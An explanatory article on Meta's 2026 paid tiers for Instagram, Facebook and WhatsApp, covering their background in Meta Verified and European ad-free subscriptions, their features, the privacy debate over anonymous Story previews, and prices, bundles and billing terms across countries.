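# Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus: Meta's paid tiers for its social apps

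## What Meta charged for before the Plus plans

Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus are monthly subscriptions that each add features to one app, which can still be used without paying. Naomi Gleit, head of product at Meta, which owns all three apps, announced the subscriptions in an Instagram video on 27 May 2026. *Meta launches paid tiers for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* (Tolomia, 2026) gives the US prices as $3.99 a month each for Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus, and $2.99 a month for WhatsApp Plus.

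In 2023, Meta began selling a verified badge, along with protection from impostors and access to support staff, mainly to people with an audience. Later that year, it began selling ad-free subscriptions to Europeans in response to new legal demands about consent. The Plus plans instead offer small extras to ordinary users who have no brand to protect and may not mind the ads. How Meta earns its money has a lot to do with why it began selling such extras only in 2026.

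### How a free app earns money

Instagram and Facebook are free to use, and businesses pay Meta to show ads among the posts. How much they will pay depends on how well Meta matches each ad to the viewer. Meta guesses who might want running shoes or a mortgage from what it knows about people, mostly from what they do in its own apps and sometimes from what they do on other companies' sites. Advertisers can then pay to reach likely buyers instead of the public at large. They do not get the underlying data. Meta states in *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in the UK* (2025) that it does not sell personal data to advertisers.

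In the same announcement, Meta said British advertisers get an average of £3.82 in revenue for every pound they spend on its ads. That figure deserves some caution because Meta sells the ads and was arguing for lighter regulation of them, and because the figure counts advertisers' sales, not their profits. Advertising brought Meta more than $55 billion in the first three months of 2026, against $1.29 billion from everything else, according to Bloomberg figures that Tolomia cites.

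This arrangement largely explains why Meta had so little subscription income for most of its history. Meta makes money even from users who never pay, because advertisers pay to reach them. An entrance fee would have driven some people away, shrinking the audience Meta sells to advertisers. It would also have made the social network less useful to those who stayed, because some of their friends would have left.

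Meta gives a more high-minded reason in *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in Europe* (2023), a post it later updated twice. It argues that advertising opens its services to people regardless of their economic status, and it promises to keep advocating for an ad-supported internet. Because this principle and Meta's commercial interest both favor advertising, it is hard to tell from Meta's conduct which mattered more.

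An optional extra avoids most of the problem, because people can stay without buying it and the audience doesn't shrink. But the first subscription Meta sold widely to users of its social apps was aimed at a much narrower group.

### Meta Verified

For years, a blue tick beside a name on a social network meant that the company running the network had checked who was behind the account. Twitter, now X, began selling the tick in November 2022. Fortune (2023) reports that a fake Eli Lilly account with a blue tick announced that insulin was free, which made the real drug maker's shares fall sharply. Many observers were therefore puzzled when Meta followed in March 2023 with Meta Verified, at $14.99 a month on iPhones and Android phones.

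As a safeguard, Meta required buyers to upload a driving licence and a video selfie, so the badge was still some evidence of identity. The subscription also includes other services. Meta finds and removes accounts that impersonate the subscriber, and the subscriber can write to a support agent at any hour. A singer, a shop or a fitness coach can lose income to an impostor, or weeks to a locked account. Someone who uses Instagram to keep up with friends has much less reason to pay.

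Meta's prices suggest the same target customers. Creators can buy a Standard plan for $14.99 a month, or $11.99 if they sign up on the web, or one of three more expensive plans that run up to $499.99. As the price rises, these plans add faster help, then the right to request a phone call, then an agent who monitors the case. Each subscription covers one profile, although a person with linked Facebook and Instagram accounts may get a discount for subscribing both. The $49.99 plan is called Plus, but it is part of Meta Verified and is unrelated to Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus or WhatsApp Plus.

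The distinction between selling identity and selling features is not entirely clear, because Meta Verified also comes with exclusive stickers, custom chat themes and better placement in search. The first two would fit in WhatsApp Plus. But hardly anyone pays $14.99 a month for stickers, and the badge, the protection and the support make up nearly all of the Standard plan.

In a statement from the launch of Meta Verified that OnMSFT reproduces, Meta said its long-term aim was a subscription valuable to everyone, including creators, businesses and "our community at large". Meta Verified served creators and businesses, and the Plus plans for the wider community came three years later.

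### The ad-free subscription

Meta's other older subscription removes ads from Facebook and Instagram and stops Meta from using subscribers' personal data for advertising. It adds no new tools. Meta offers it only where regulators have pressed the company over personalised ads, and openly says it does so to comply.

The pressure began with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which allows a company to process personal data only if it has one of several legal grounds, such as consent. In July 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, gave a ruling that pushed Meta to rely on consent. According to Fortune (2024), Meta had to get users' consent before showing them ads, which threatened its business of tailoring ads to what people do online. Regulators had already rejected Meta's earlier approach, and in August 2023 the company said it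 would switch to consent for European users.

From November 2023, users in the EU, the rest of the European Economic Area and Switzerland could either agree to personalised ads and keep using Meta's apps for free, or refuse and pay €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone. The phone price was higher because Apple and Google take a fee on purchases made through their app stores. Only adults could subscribe. Lawyers call this arrangement "consent or pay". Consent means little unless people can refuse, but if refusing were free and easy, a great many might do so, and Meta would lose the data that makes its ads valuable. Meta argued that the court's judgment had expressly accepted a subscription as part of a valid way to obtain consent.

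That defence dealt with the privacy law but did not satisfy the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces a second law, the Digital Markets Act. This act applies to "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that other businesses can hardly avoid. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) sets out the rule that the Commission found Meta had broken. A gatekeeper must ask for consent before it combines a person's data across its services, and must offer anyone who refuses a less personalised but otherwise equivalent alternative. Meta offered no free version of Facebook with less tracking, so users had to either accept full tracking or pay a monthly fee.

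In November 2024, Meta cut the subscription to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 on phones, and added a third option of free use with "less personalised" ads. Meta picks these ads from what a person is looking at in the current session and a short list of facts, including age, location, gender and how the person responds to ads. It warned that these ads would be less interesting, and it introduced ad breaks that viewers cannot skip for a few seconds. Meta said the breaks would keep the option worthwhile for advertisers, but they also made the more private choice more annoying to use.

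On 23 April 2025 the Commission nevertheless fined Meta €200 million over the original two-way choice, as it announced in *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). Talks continued, and in December Meta agreed to give EU users new options in January 2026, according to the Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). Users could share all their data and see fully personalised ads, or share less and see ads with more limited personalisation. The Commission called this the first time that Meta's social networks had offered such a choice. Meta had already been offering its own version of less personalised ads for more than a year, so the Commission evidently did not consider that version good enough. Meta has complained throughout that EU regulators demand more than the law requires.

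Britain is outside the EU, so the Digital Markets Act does not apply there. The relevant regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection. The ICO published guidance on "consent or pay" on 23 January 2025, according to PPC Land (2025), and on 26 September Meta announced a British ad-free subscription in response. It costs £2.99 a month on the web and £3.99 in the iPhone and Android apps. One subscription can cover all of a person's linked Facebook and Instagram accounts, with an automatic extra charge of £2 or £3 for each account after the first. The price was well below the EU price, and Meta said it had set it with the ICO's guidance in mind.

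British users who don't pay still see personalised ads. They can adjust them in the usual settings, but Meta announced no free, less personalised option like the one in the EU. Meta praised the British approach as friendlier to growth and accused EU regulators of overreach. Britons pay less than EU users to remove ads, but EU users who mainly object to tracking can reduce it for free.

Bloomberg's *Meta Set to Launch Paid Version of Facebook and Instagram for UK* (2025) converted the £2.99 price of Meta's British ad-free subscription to $4, almost exactly what an American pays for Instagram Plus. The British subscription removes the ads from one account, while Instagram Plus adds some features to one app. Removing ads from a linked Facebook and Instagram account costs a Briton £4.99 a month on the web. None of the launch features that MacRumors' *Meta Wants You to Pay for Instagram, Facebook,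 and WhatsApp Now* lists for the Plus plans removes advertising. That difference matters more to Meta than the similar price, because an ad-free subscriber's fee has to make up for the advertising income Meta gives up on that person, while a Plus subscriber's fee is added to that income.

### From the January plans to the May launch

Meta confirmed to the technology site TechCrunch on 26 January 2026 that it would test paid plans on all three apps (Lacsina, 2026, *Meta to test premium subscriptions on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp*). Each app would have its own subscription, separate from Meta Verified, and the core of each app would stay free. Analysts at Forrester described a package that prominently featured artificial intelligence, with more use of the Meta AI assistant, access to the newly acquired AI agent Manus, and premium access to Meta's AI video generator, Vibes. Instagram would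 also test a few features with no obvious link to AI, such as anonymous viewing of Stories. A Story is a post that normally disappears after 24 hours and shows its author who has viewed it.

Those Instagram features reached the public first. Meta began testing Instagram Plus on 30 March, and the test was soon reported in Mexico, Japan and the Philippines. Meta confirmed the test but did not list the countries, so it may have run elsewhere too, according to heise online's *Meta tests "Instagram Plus" with new premium features*. Testers could watch a Story without appearing among its viewers and see how often people rewatched their own. They could also sort followers into any number of separate audiences and keep a Story up for 48 hours, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Tests Instagram Premium*.

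The price varied widely by country. BGR's *Instagram Finally Found A Premium Feature You Might Want* found Meta charging 39 pesos a month in Mexico (about $2.20), 319 yen in Japan ($2) and 65 pesos in the Philippines ($1.07). BGR guessed from these prices that the US price would be between $2.99 and $3.99, and noted that Snapchat, a rival app, already charged $3.99 for its subscription. Meta settled on $3.99 too, more than three times what testers in the Philippines paid. Digital products often cost more in richer countries, so the gap is not unusual, but it made the spring tests weak evidence of how many Americans would pay $3.99.

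WhatsApp followed in April with a test of a paid subscription that included 18 chat themes, custom icons and exclusive ringtones, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp is testing a paid subscription at EUR 2.49 per month* (2026). MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Paid 'Plus' Subscription Tier* (2026) adds that subscribers could pin 20 chats instead of three and apply one theme or notification setting to a group of chats at once. The test version showed a price of €2.49 a month in Europe and "$29" in Mexico. The latter must mean 29 Mexican pesos, which use the same sign as the dollar and were worth roughly $1.60 at the rate BGR used. Messages, calls and end-to-end encryption stayed free.

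In a statement quoted by PhoneArena (2026), Meta called this a small test to gather feedback and make sure it was building something people would find valuable. The worldwide launch came little more than five weeks after the first reports of the WhatsApp test. That is long enough to find out whether people will try a subscription, but not whether they will keep it. MacRumors thought users might get a free first month, in which case hardly any testers can have reached a second payment by the time Gleit made her announcement. Facebook Plus may have been tested even less, since The Keyword's account of the lead-up to the launch mentions tests only on Instagram and WhatsApp.

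Meta left the AI tools out of the plans it released in May, a large change from the January outline. It had moved them into separate, more expensive subscriptions, which it would begin testing in a handful of countries under a new brand, Meta One. The three Plus plans kept the Story tools, themes and ringtones. Meta also kept the idea of one subscription per app, though it promised a bundle as well.

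Gleit said in the video that Meta was "starting to roll out" the plans, and Fox Business' *Meta rolls out paid subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* reported that the worldwide release would take some weeks. Malay Mail's *Meta launches paid subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* (2026) described the launch as a major push to reduce the company's dependence on advertising, at a time when investors were questioning how much it spends on AI.

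Meta said Meta Verified would remain available alongside the new plans "for now", according to Tolomia's report. Android Central's *Meta unveils app subscriptions* likewise reported that the launch would not affect it. In the remarks that the press quoted from her video, Gleit said Meta One would eventually bring the company's subscriptions across all its apps together in one place. If so, Meta Verified had a limited future as a separate product. One of the Meta One plans that Meta was about to test for creators and businesses already included a verified badge and protection from impersonation, for the same $14.99 a month.

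Meta launched Meta One more widely on 15 September 2026, with plans from $2.99 to $499 a month (Bell, 2026, *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*). By November, Meta had put a notice at the top of its Meta Verified page that the features were now available in Meta One, though the old plans and prices were still listed further down. Meta now offers the blue verification badge to subscribers of the four Meta One plans for creators and businesses, once they have proved their identity. The Plus plans, including Instagram Plus at $3.99 a month, do not include the badge.

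## What each Plus plan adds to its app

Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus each add a set of small features, nearly all of which extend things that everyone can do in the app for free. 9to5Mac's *Instagram Plus launches on iPhone, here’s every new feature* described the May launch as confusing, with the news arriving through another outlet and a video that was hard to find. Instagram did not publish its list of 11 features until about a week later, when its head, Adam Mosseri, also told users in a video that they could sign up in their profile settings.

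### Instagram Plus

Seven of the 11 features concern Stories. A free user can show a Story to all followers or to one hand-picked list called Close Friends. Subscribers get more control over how long a Story lasts, who sees it and how prominently it appears, and they learn more about its viewers.

The simplest change is that subscribers can keep a Story up for 48 hours instead of 24. Free users have to save a Story to their Highlights, the lasting collections on a profile, to keep it up longer than a day. Android Authority noted that Instagram had never let a Story run for two days without that step. Followers notice only that the Story is still there the next day, which helps most with friends who don't open the app daily.

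Story Spotlight moves a subscriber's Story to the front of the line-up that followers see, as Peitz, Stelzner and Potter explain in an article for marketers. Subscribers can do this once a week, according to *Meta launches Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp subscriptions, with more to come* (2026). Other people's Stories move back as a result, though they may not know it. Spotlight also becomes less useful as more people buy it, because a follower with twenty subscribing friends could have several spotlighted Stories waiting at once, and only one can come first.

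Subscribers can also create unlimited audience lists in addition to Close Friends, such as one for colleagues and another for cousins. Free users have only Close Friends, so they have to edit that list whenever they want to share with a different group.

Instagram Plus subscribers can add a post to their profile or Highlights while keeping it out of followers' feeds, the streams of posts people scroll through in the app. An ordinary post goes on the profile and can also appear in those feeds. Visitors to the profile will still find the subscriber's post, but followers get no prompt to look. This suits someone who wants to add old holiday pictures without bothering everyone.

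Instagram Plus subscribers can see the total number of repeat views on their Stories. Free users can't see this total, and Instagram has never shown anyone which viewers rewatched. In July, Fact Crescendo's *No, Instagram Does Not Let Users See Who Rewatched Their Stories* (2026) checked viral posts claiming that users might be able to see who had rewatched their Stories against Meta's announcements and help pages, and rated the claim misleading.

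Instagram describes the figure as the number of times people replayed the Story, so one friend who replays it five times would add five. Press reports from the launch described it as the number of people who rewatched. If a subscriber posts a Story to a list with one person on it, any replays are almost certainly that person's, unless Instagram withholds the count for very small audiences.

Subscribers can also search the list of viewers for a name without anyone else noticing. Free users have to scroll to find it. Searching saves a few seconds when there are 40 viewers, but with 4,000 it may be the only practical way to check whether a particular person watched.

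Most of the remaining features are decorative. When a subscriber reacts to a friend's Story with a Super Heart, animated hearts burst across the screen, and the reaction stands out in the friend's inbox. Visitors to a subscriber's profile may see an unusual font in the bio and up to six pinned posts, more than a free user can pin. A custom app icon appears only on the subscriber's own phone.

By 15 September, Meta had added more features to Instagram Plus, according to the announcement that Releasebot's *Facebook Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. Subscribers could now use special fonts in Stories and direct messages, preview direct messages, and get a notification when certain people viewed their Story.

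A free user can find out that a former partner watched a Story only by opening the list of viewers. A subscriber gets an alert, so they may also learn roughly when the person watched. Meta did not mention any notice to the person watching. It also gave no details of the message previews, so it is unclear whether the sender can tell that a subscriber has looked.

### Facebook Plus

It is less clear what Facebook Plus adds. MacRumors reported in May that it included most of the features of Instagram Plus, but did not say which were missing. Fox 5 NY's *Meta unveils subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp* listed enhanced Story tools, animated reactions and ways to personalise a profile. In its September price list, Meta named only custom app icons and super hearts, followed by "and more".

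Facebook Stories work much like Instagram's, so a tool that appears in both plans presumably does much the same thing in each. But Facebook Plus may not include a given Instagram Plus feature. Meta warns that benefits vary by region, app and account, and it shows people the features available to them during sign-up, before they pay. Someone who wants Facebook Plus for 48-hour Stories, for example, can check for them there.

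The September announcement made Facebook Plus a little more distinct from the other plans by extending super reactions to Reels, Meta's short videos, and to posts in the main Feed. A reaction to a Story is mostly between two people, whereas others can usually see reactions to a Feed post. If the animated super reactions work the same way, a subscriber's friends will see more of them, whether or not those friends pay for the plan.

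Meta was also adding ways to customise Messenger, the chat app connected to Facebook, and offering more statistics on Reels, which will mainly interest people who make them. Meta did not list the Messenger options. Some subscribers may not have had the Facebook additions by then, because Meta wrote that Facebook Plus "is adding" the Messenger options, while it described the new Instagram features as recently added.

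### WhatsApp Plus

WhatsApp Plus mostly changes how the app looks and makes chats easier to organise. *WhatsApp Plus is rolling out premium features to iOS users*, by WABetaInfo, a site that follows WhatsApp's test versions, describes the plan as it stood during the spring test. The plan's 18 themes replaced WhatsApp's usual green, which free users have, with colours such as Charcoal Grey and Fuchsia Pink. Some of the 14 app icons had a glitter effect, and the 10 extra ringtones had names such as Murmur and Carnival. Meta may have changed the numbers since, but its May launch included the same kinds of feature.

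Other people notice very little of what WhatsApp Plus changes. According to a guide by the software vendor Chakra HQ, the people a subscriber messages can't see the subscriber's theme. Premium stickers are an exception, because sending one briefly plays an animation over the whole conversation. Recipients who don't subscribe see the animation too but can't download the premium packs, so the stickers also advertise WhatsApp Plus to them.

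The practical features, such as extra pinned chats, are for people with many chats. All users can sort their chats into lists, such as work and family, but only subscribers can change the settings for a whole list at once, for example to make calls from colleagues sound different from calls from relatives. None of this is available in WhatsApp Business, the separate app for companies.

WhatsApp later began giving some Android testers a way to customize message reactions, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp Plus gets custom emoji reactions on Android*. The app suggests six emoji when a user reacts to a message, and Plus subscribers can replace any of them. Free users can see this setting but can't change it. They lose little, because they can still pick a reaction from the full emoji keyboard.

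In September, Meta said it would "soon test" two more substantial features. One was storage for backups of chats and media. The other, Focus Schedules, would automatically mute or hide chosen chats at set times, such as a work group at weekends.

Unlike a new ringtone, backup storage would cost Meta money for every subscriber who used it, and subscribers would find it harder to give up. Cancelling today means losing features such as a purple theme, but someone with years of family photographs in a paid backup would presumably have to move them first.

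### Four kinds of feature

Nearly every feature in the plans gives the subscriber a different look, a way to save effort, information about other people, or control over who sees a post and how prominently it appears. The table sorts the features that Meta had launched or begun rolling out, along with WhatsApp's emoji test, but leaves out the two kinds of preview.

| | Instagram Plus | Facebook Plus | WhatsApp Plus |
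|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | App icons, fonts, Super Hearts | App icons, profile options, super reactions, Messenger options | Themes, app icons, ringtones, stickers |
| Convenience | Search of the viewer list | None clearly described | More pinned chats, settings for whole lists, choice of suggested emoji |
| Information about other people | Count of repeat views, alerts about certain viewers | More figures on Reels | None |
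| Visibility | Spotlight, 48-hour Stories, audience lists, more profile pins, profile-only posts | Some Story tools, not fully listed | None |

WhatsApp Plus has none of the features in the lower half of the table. People use WhatsApp mainly to talk to people they already know, and the plan offers no way to reach more people or study what they do. Meta can charge for both on Instagram, where people post to a wider audience and wonder who sees their posts.

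The lower half also leaves it unclear whom Instagram Plus is for. *Meta launches Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp subscriptions, with more to come* described the features as mainly for creators and people trying to build a following, though it thought heavy users might like them too. Instagram writes about friends instead, and put Spotlight under the heading "Get closer to who matters". Professionals would probably find one Spotlight a week too little. Meta's more expensive plans for creators offer much more, including detailed comparisons with similar profiles and scheduled posts. Amateurs who care how many people watch are likelier to buy Instagram Plus.

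The four kinds overlap. A search box is a convenience when the list is short, but when the list is too long to read, it gives the list's owner information they would never have found by scrolling. The hidden preview is harder to classify.

### Watching a Story unseen

Story Preview lets a subscriber look at a Story without appearing in its author's list of viewers. Reporting on the March test, Bloomberg Government's *Instagram Testing New Premium Subscription Offering* (2026) described this as viewing a Story without its author knowing, and Android Authority wrote that subscribers could "secretly view" Stories.

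Meta describes the feature a little more narrowly. A spokesperson said that people would be able to see some of a Story this way, according to The Shortcut's *‘Instagram Plus’, a new premium subscription service with exclusive perks*, and Instagram's page for the plan uses the word "peek", so the preview may be partial. If the Story is a single photograph, though, a glimpse is often enough to take it in.

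Instagram has classified the Story preview in two ways. The launch list put it under "See previews and insights", with the count of repeat views, while the plan's own page puts it under "Privacy and personalization", with the custom icon. Free followers can watch the same Story, so subscribers are in effect paying to stay off the list of viewers shown to the person who posted it.

In that sense the preview is a visibility feature, much like an audience list. But an audience list lets authors decide who sees their own Stories, while the preview lets a subscriber decide what a Story's author finds out. The author loses information that Instagram would otherwise have provided, and sorting features by what the buyer gains hides that loss.

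The objection to the preview is that people have posted Stories expecting to see who watched, and viewers can now pay to stay off that list without the poster being notified. Some people just enjoy the attention, but others use the list to notice when a former partner, an employer or a persistent stranger keeps looking, and decide what to post next accordingly. Instagram's descriptions of the feature mention no setting that lets people block previews of their Stories.

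Previews give authors some reason to doubt the viewer list even for Stories that no subscriber has previewed. Before, an author could be fairly sure that someone missing from the list hadn't watched. Now that person may be a subscriber who previewed the Story, and authors have no obvious way to tell which followers pay.

That doubt also makes other features in the same $3.99-a-month plan less reliable. Instagram promotes searching the viewer list as a quick way to check whether a specific person viewed a Story, but the search may miss another subscriber who previewed it. The new alerts about certain viewers have the same weakness, unless previews trigger them, which would defeat the purpose of previewing.

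Meta does not appear to have answered the objection directly, but Instagram's launch list described the preview as a way to watch "without the pressure to react", which suggests the answer that viewers have an interest in privacy too. Someone may want to see a friend's holiday without feeling obliged to compliment it, or may not want a manager to know that they were on Instagram at two in the morning. Instagram doesn't tell people who looked at the photos on their profiles, and few users think that is wrong. On this view, the viewer list is a peculiarity of Stories that nobody has a right to see.

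This is a reasonable argument for letting viewers hide, but a weaker one for letting only subscribers hide, because free users have just as much interest in privacy. Meta could also have required anyone who watches in secret to give up the list of their own viewers, but Instagram mentions no such condition.

A second reply is that hidden viewing is not new. The Chrome Web Store listing *Ghostify helps you view Instagram stories without a trace* offers a browser extension that does the same for people who use Instagram on the web, including on private accounts they already follow. People could therefore already stay off the list of viewers. Still, few will find and install an extension for watching Stories on a computer, and many more may use a feature inside the app. Meta also compiles the list from which it now sells an exemption, whereas the extension is an outsider's way around it.

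The objection is stronger about the viewer list than about access. Instagram presents the preview as a way to stay off that list, not as a way to see restricted Stories, and authors can still limit a Story to Close Friends for free. That keeps out people the author already distrusts, but not a follower the author would come to distrust only after seeing their name on every Story. Most people probably lose only the chance to satisfy a little curiosity, but those who check the list out of fear lose a warning that someone is watching them closely.

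### Whether paying removes the ads

None of the Plus plans removes ads, and neither do the bundles that Meta sells under the Meta One name. Meta's overview of the bundles, from Core to Max, doesn't list ad removal as a benefit of any of them. Meta's help page on Core lists the features of the three Plus plans and a larger AI allowance. Meta describes Premium as including everything in Core, with a still larger AI allowance.

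*Meta Introduces Meta One Subscription Service for Ad-Free Experience* (Miller, 2026) mistakenly reported in May that Meta One would give customers Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp without ads, starting at $7.99 a month. The $7.99 plan was Meta One Plus, which Meta was about to test for people who wanted to use its AI more. MacRumors' account of the same plan lists more computing power, reasoning and image generation, but doesn't mention removing ads. The mistake is understandable, because Meta does sell an ad-free subscription in the EU and Britain, and people who have paid for YouTube Premium may well expect a paid tier to remove ads.

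Meta's help pages on the bundles don't say that subscribers will still see ads, so this correction rests on the absence of ad removal from the listed benefits. Meta is unlikely to have left it out by mistake, because it would be among the most attractive benefits and the pages list even minor ones, such as a bolder "Follow" button. The pages are partly out of date, since they still say Meta One is in limited testing. But the September announcement, which gives the prices and main benefits of every plan, doesn't mention ad removal either.

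Paying customers may see extra promotion in the Facebook Feed, because the $49.99 Advanced plan for creators and businesses offers a chance to be featured there. In the UK, Super Hearts and ad-free Instagram require separate subscriptions.

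## Prices, bundles and conditions

Meta sells the three Plus plans separately or together in a bundle called Core, which also allows more use of Meta's AI. In the United States, Core costs less than the three plans bought separately. In Japan and India it costs more, although Meta describes the bundle as discounted.

### Prices in four markets

The table compares monthly prices since the September launch. The US prices come from Qureshi (2026), *‘Meta One’ Subscriptions Launched for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp*. The article appeared on a Canadian site, but its figures match Meta's US dollar prices, so Canadians may pay different amounts. Meta supplied the euro prices to Reason Why, a Spanish marketing publication, for *Llega Meta One*. The Indian prices come from Kanchwala (2026), *Meta One Subscription Bundle For Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp Launched In India*.

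| | Instagram Plus | Facebook Plus | WhatsApp Plus | All three separately | Core | Core compared with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $3.99 | $3.99 | $2.99 | $10.97 | $7.99 | $2.98 less (27%) |
| Europe (euro prices) | €2.99 | €2.99 | €2.49 | €8.47 | €6.99 | €1.48 less (17%) |
| Japan | ¥319 | ¥319 | ¥239 | ¥877 | ¥949 | ¥72 more (8%) |
| India | Rs 99 | Rs 99 | Rs 79 | Rs 277 | Rs 549 | Rs 272 more (98%) |

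Meta kept some prices from the spring tests, including those for Instagram Plus in Japan and WhatsApp Plus in Europe. In Pakistan, WhatsApp Plus cost testers 229 Pakistani rupees, which Gizbot converted to about 77 Indian rupees, almost exactly what Indians now pay. ARY News' *WhatsApp introduces paid subscription plan with new customization features* gave the same price but warned that prices could change before the wider release.

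### Whether Core is a discount

In the US, Core costs one cent more than Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus together, and it also includes WhatsApp Plus and the extra AI use. Someone who wants only Instagram Plus would pay twice as much for Core.

Sellers often price bundles this way because buyers value the parts differently. Suppose an American would pay up to $4 a month for Instagram Plus, $2.50 for Facebook Plus and $2 for WhatsApp Plus. Without a bundle, they would buy only Instagram Plus. But the three plans together are worth $8.50 to them, so this person would buy Core at $7.99, and Meta would collect $4 more a month.

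Meta loses $2.98 a month on each Core subscriber who would otherwise have bought all three plans separately. Three people who upgrade to Core from a single $3.99 plan make up for four of those subscribers, leaving aside the cost of the AI. Hardly anyone is likely to want all three sets of extras at full price, so the US discount probably costs Meta little.

That reasoning doesn't apply in Japan or India. A user who wants the three Plus plans but not AI can buy them separately and save ¥72 a month in Japan or Rs 272 a month in India, where the saving is nearly half the price of Core. In both countries the extra money pays for AI use, so Core there is better understood as an AI subscription that includes the Plus plans.

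Meta writes on its help page for Core that subscribers get the Plus benefits "at a discounted price compared to subscribing separately". This is correct for the US and euro prices, but wrong for Japan and India if it means that the whole bundle costs less than the three plans combined.

Meta could answer that the discount applies only to the part of the price that covers the Plus plans, and that the rest pays for AI. It lists the AI allowance as a separate benefit, and it makes the same discount claim about Premium, the larger bundle. That claim can hardly refer to Premium's total price, which is $19.99 in the US, far more than the three plans cost separately. But then buyers can't check the discount, because Meta doesn't say how much of the price is for AI. Meta may also have written the claim with American prices in mind.

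Buyers can't easily judge the value of the AI part either. Meta declined to give the exact usage limits for Core and Premium because they can vary by country and other factors, according to *Meta розширює можливості підписки з орієнтацією на штучний інтелект* (Сизов, 2026). An Indian subscriber therefore doesn't know how many images or videos the extra Rs 272 buys, or whether an American gets the same number.

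### Why prices differ by country

Reason Why reports that Meta says prices and benefits may vary by region, app and account. Meta gave no reason. Variation by account could mean that two people in the same country see different prices. Gizbot says WhatsApp Plus is priced by region to keep it affordable around the world, but does not attribute that explanation to Meta.

General economics offers a similar explanation that is less flattering to Meta. Once Meta has designed a chat theme, giving it to another subscriber costs almost nothing, so Meta gains even from a very low price if the subscriber would otherwise pay nothing. With a single world price, Meta would either put off most Indians or charge Americans less than they are willing to pay. It makes more money by charging each country roughly what people there will pay.

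Charging different prices in different countries works only if people in the higher-priced countries can't easily buy at the lower prices. Social app subscriptions suit this kind of pricing because buyers can't resell them as they could a phone or a book. Apple and Google also assign each store account to a country, which makes it awkward to buy from another country's store.

The price of Core varies less between countries than the price of the Plus plans. At the exchange rate Gizbot used before the launch, Instagram Plus costs Rs 99 (about €0.90) in India, roughly 30% of the European price, while Core costs about 72% of the European price. The difference is smaller in Japan, where Instagram Plus costs about half the US price and Core about three-quarters at the spring exchange rate.

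The most likely reason is that each AI video a subscriber generates uses computing power, which costs Meta about the same whether the subscriber lives in Mumbai or Madrid. Meta can sell a ringtone at almost any price without losing money, but not AI video. Meta has not confirmed this, and the argument would be weaker if subscribers in countries with lower prices got smaller AI allowances.

Ability to pay doesn't fully explain the price differences between countries. Japan is a rich country, yet its users pay only about half as much as Americans for Instagram Plus, partly because the yen is weak. Taxes also make prices harder to compare, since European and Japanese consumer prices normally include sales tax and American prices don't.

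Meta also doesn't seem to set each app's price by its local popularity. WhatsApp Plus costs between 75% and 83% of the price of Instagram Plus in all four markets. The ratio is the same in Japan, where most people use a rival messaging app, LINE, as in the US. Meta may have set the relative prices once and then adjusted them together for each country.

### What Apple and Google keep

People who subscribe in one of Meta's phone apps pay through Apple's or Google's app store, which keeps a commission and passes the rest on to Meta. Meta has not published the commission on these plans, but the stores' usual rates give a rough idea. Apple's standard commission has long been 30% of the subscription price in the first year and 15% after that. Google's has been 15% from the start of the subscription.

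The store takes $1.20 of a $3.99 payment at the 30% rate, leaving Meta $2.79, and 60 cents at the 15% rate, leaving $3.39. An iPhone user who stays for a second year would therefore bring Meta about a fifth more each month at the same price. Of the $7.99 for Core, Meta keeps $5.59 at 30% and $6.79 at 15%.

These sums are only illustrative. Courts and regulators have been pushing both stores to lower their fees or allow other ways to pay, and the rules now differ between countries. A company as large as Meta may also have negotiated its own terms.

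Meta's older subscriptions are cheaper on the web, where no app store takes a commission. The Plus plans and Core apparently aren't cheaper there, since press reports from September give only one price for each. Meta says Core is available on the web as well as on phones, but also that the subscriber's app store handles billing. If Meta later takes card payments directly, it could lower the web price or keep the money it saves on commission.

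### Trials, renewal and cancellation

First-time subscribers may get a free trial, depending on where they live. When it ends, the store charges them the monthly fee unless they have cancelled. People can't extend the trial by cancelling and signing up again, because Meta keeps the original end date.

Trials also make it harder to tell how many people pay. Meta One had reached 15 million "subscriptions and trials" by the launch in September, according to Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026), but some of those users had presumably not paid yet.

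After the trial, the subscription renews every month on the date of the original purchase. Someone who subscribed on the 31st pays on the last day of shorter months. If a payment fails, the store charges the subscriber's backup payment method. A subscriber without one may get a short grace period before losing the subscription.

Meta advises subscribers to cancel at least 24 hours before the billing period ends, or they may have to pay for another month. Those who cancel keep the features until the end of the period they have paid for, but Meta gives no refund or credit unless the law requires it. Deleting the app or signing out does not end the subscription.

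Changing phones can also make a subscription harder to manage. In Meta's example, someone who subscribed through Instagram on an Android phone must use Instagram, an Android device and the same Google account to view or update the subscription. If that person switches to an iPhone, the subscription won't appear in the iPhone's settings. They can still cancel through their Google account, and Meta also lets people cancel from a computer through Accounts Center, the settings page that connects a person's Meta accounts.

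These terms are ordinary for app store subscriptions. They matter more when the monthly charge is small, because people may not notice $2.99 on a bill, or may not think it worth finding an old account to cancel the subscription.

### Who can subscribe

Meta requires Core subscribers to be at least 18, or to have reached the age of majority where they live. Teenagers below that age can use Instagram, and are probably among the people most interested in fonts and animated hearts, but they can't buy the bundle.

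Subscribers to Core also need an active personal account in good standing, as do subscribers to Premium. Facebook Pages and Instagram business accounts don't qualify for either plan. WhatsApp Plus also excludes business accounts, and it has limited support on computers, according to iGeeksBlog's *WhatsApp Plus explained*. A business that wants the extra features has to buy one of Meta's professional plans. The cheapest costs $14.99 a month in the US and includes the benefits of all three Plus plans.

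Meta says that its paid benefits are not intended for governments, political bodies or politicians, and that it may revoke the subscriptions of any who use them. The exclusion covers every kind of account, but Meta doesn't explain on the same page how it applies to, say, a local councillor who buys Instagram Plus for a private account.

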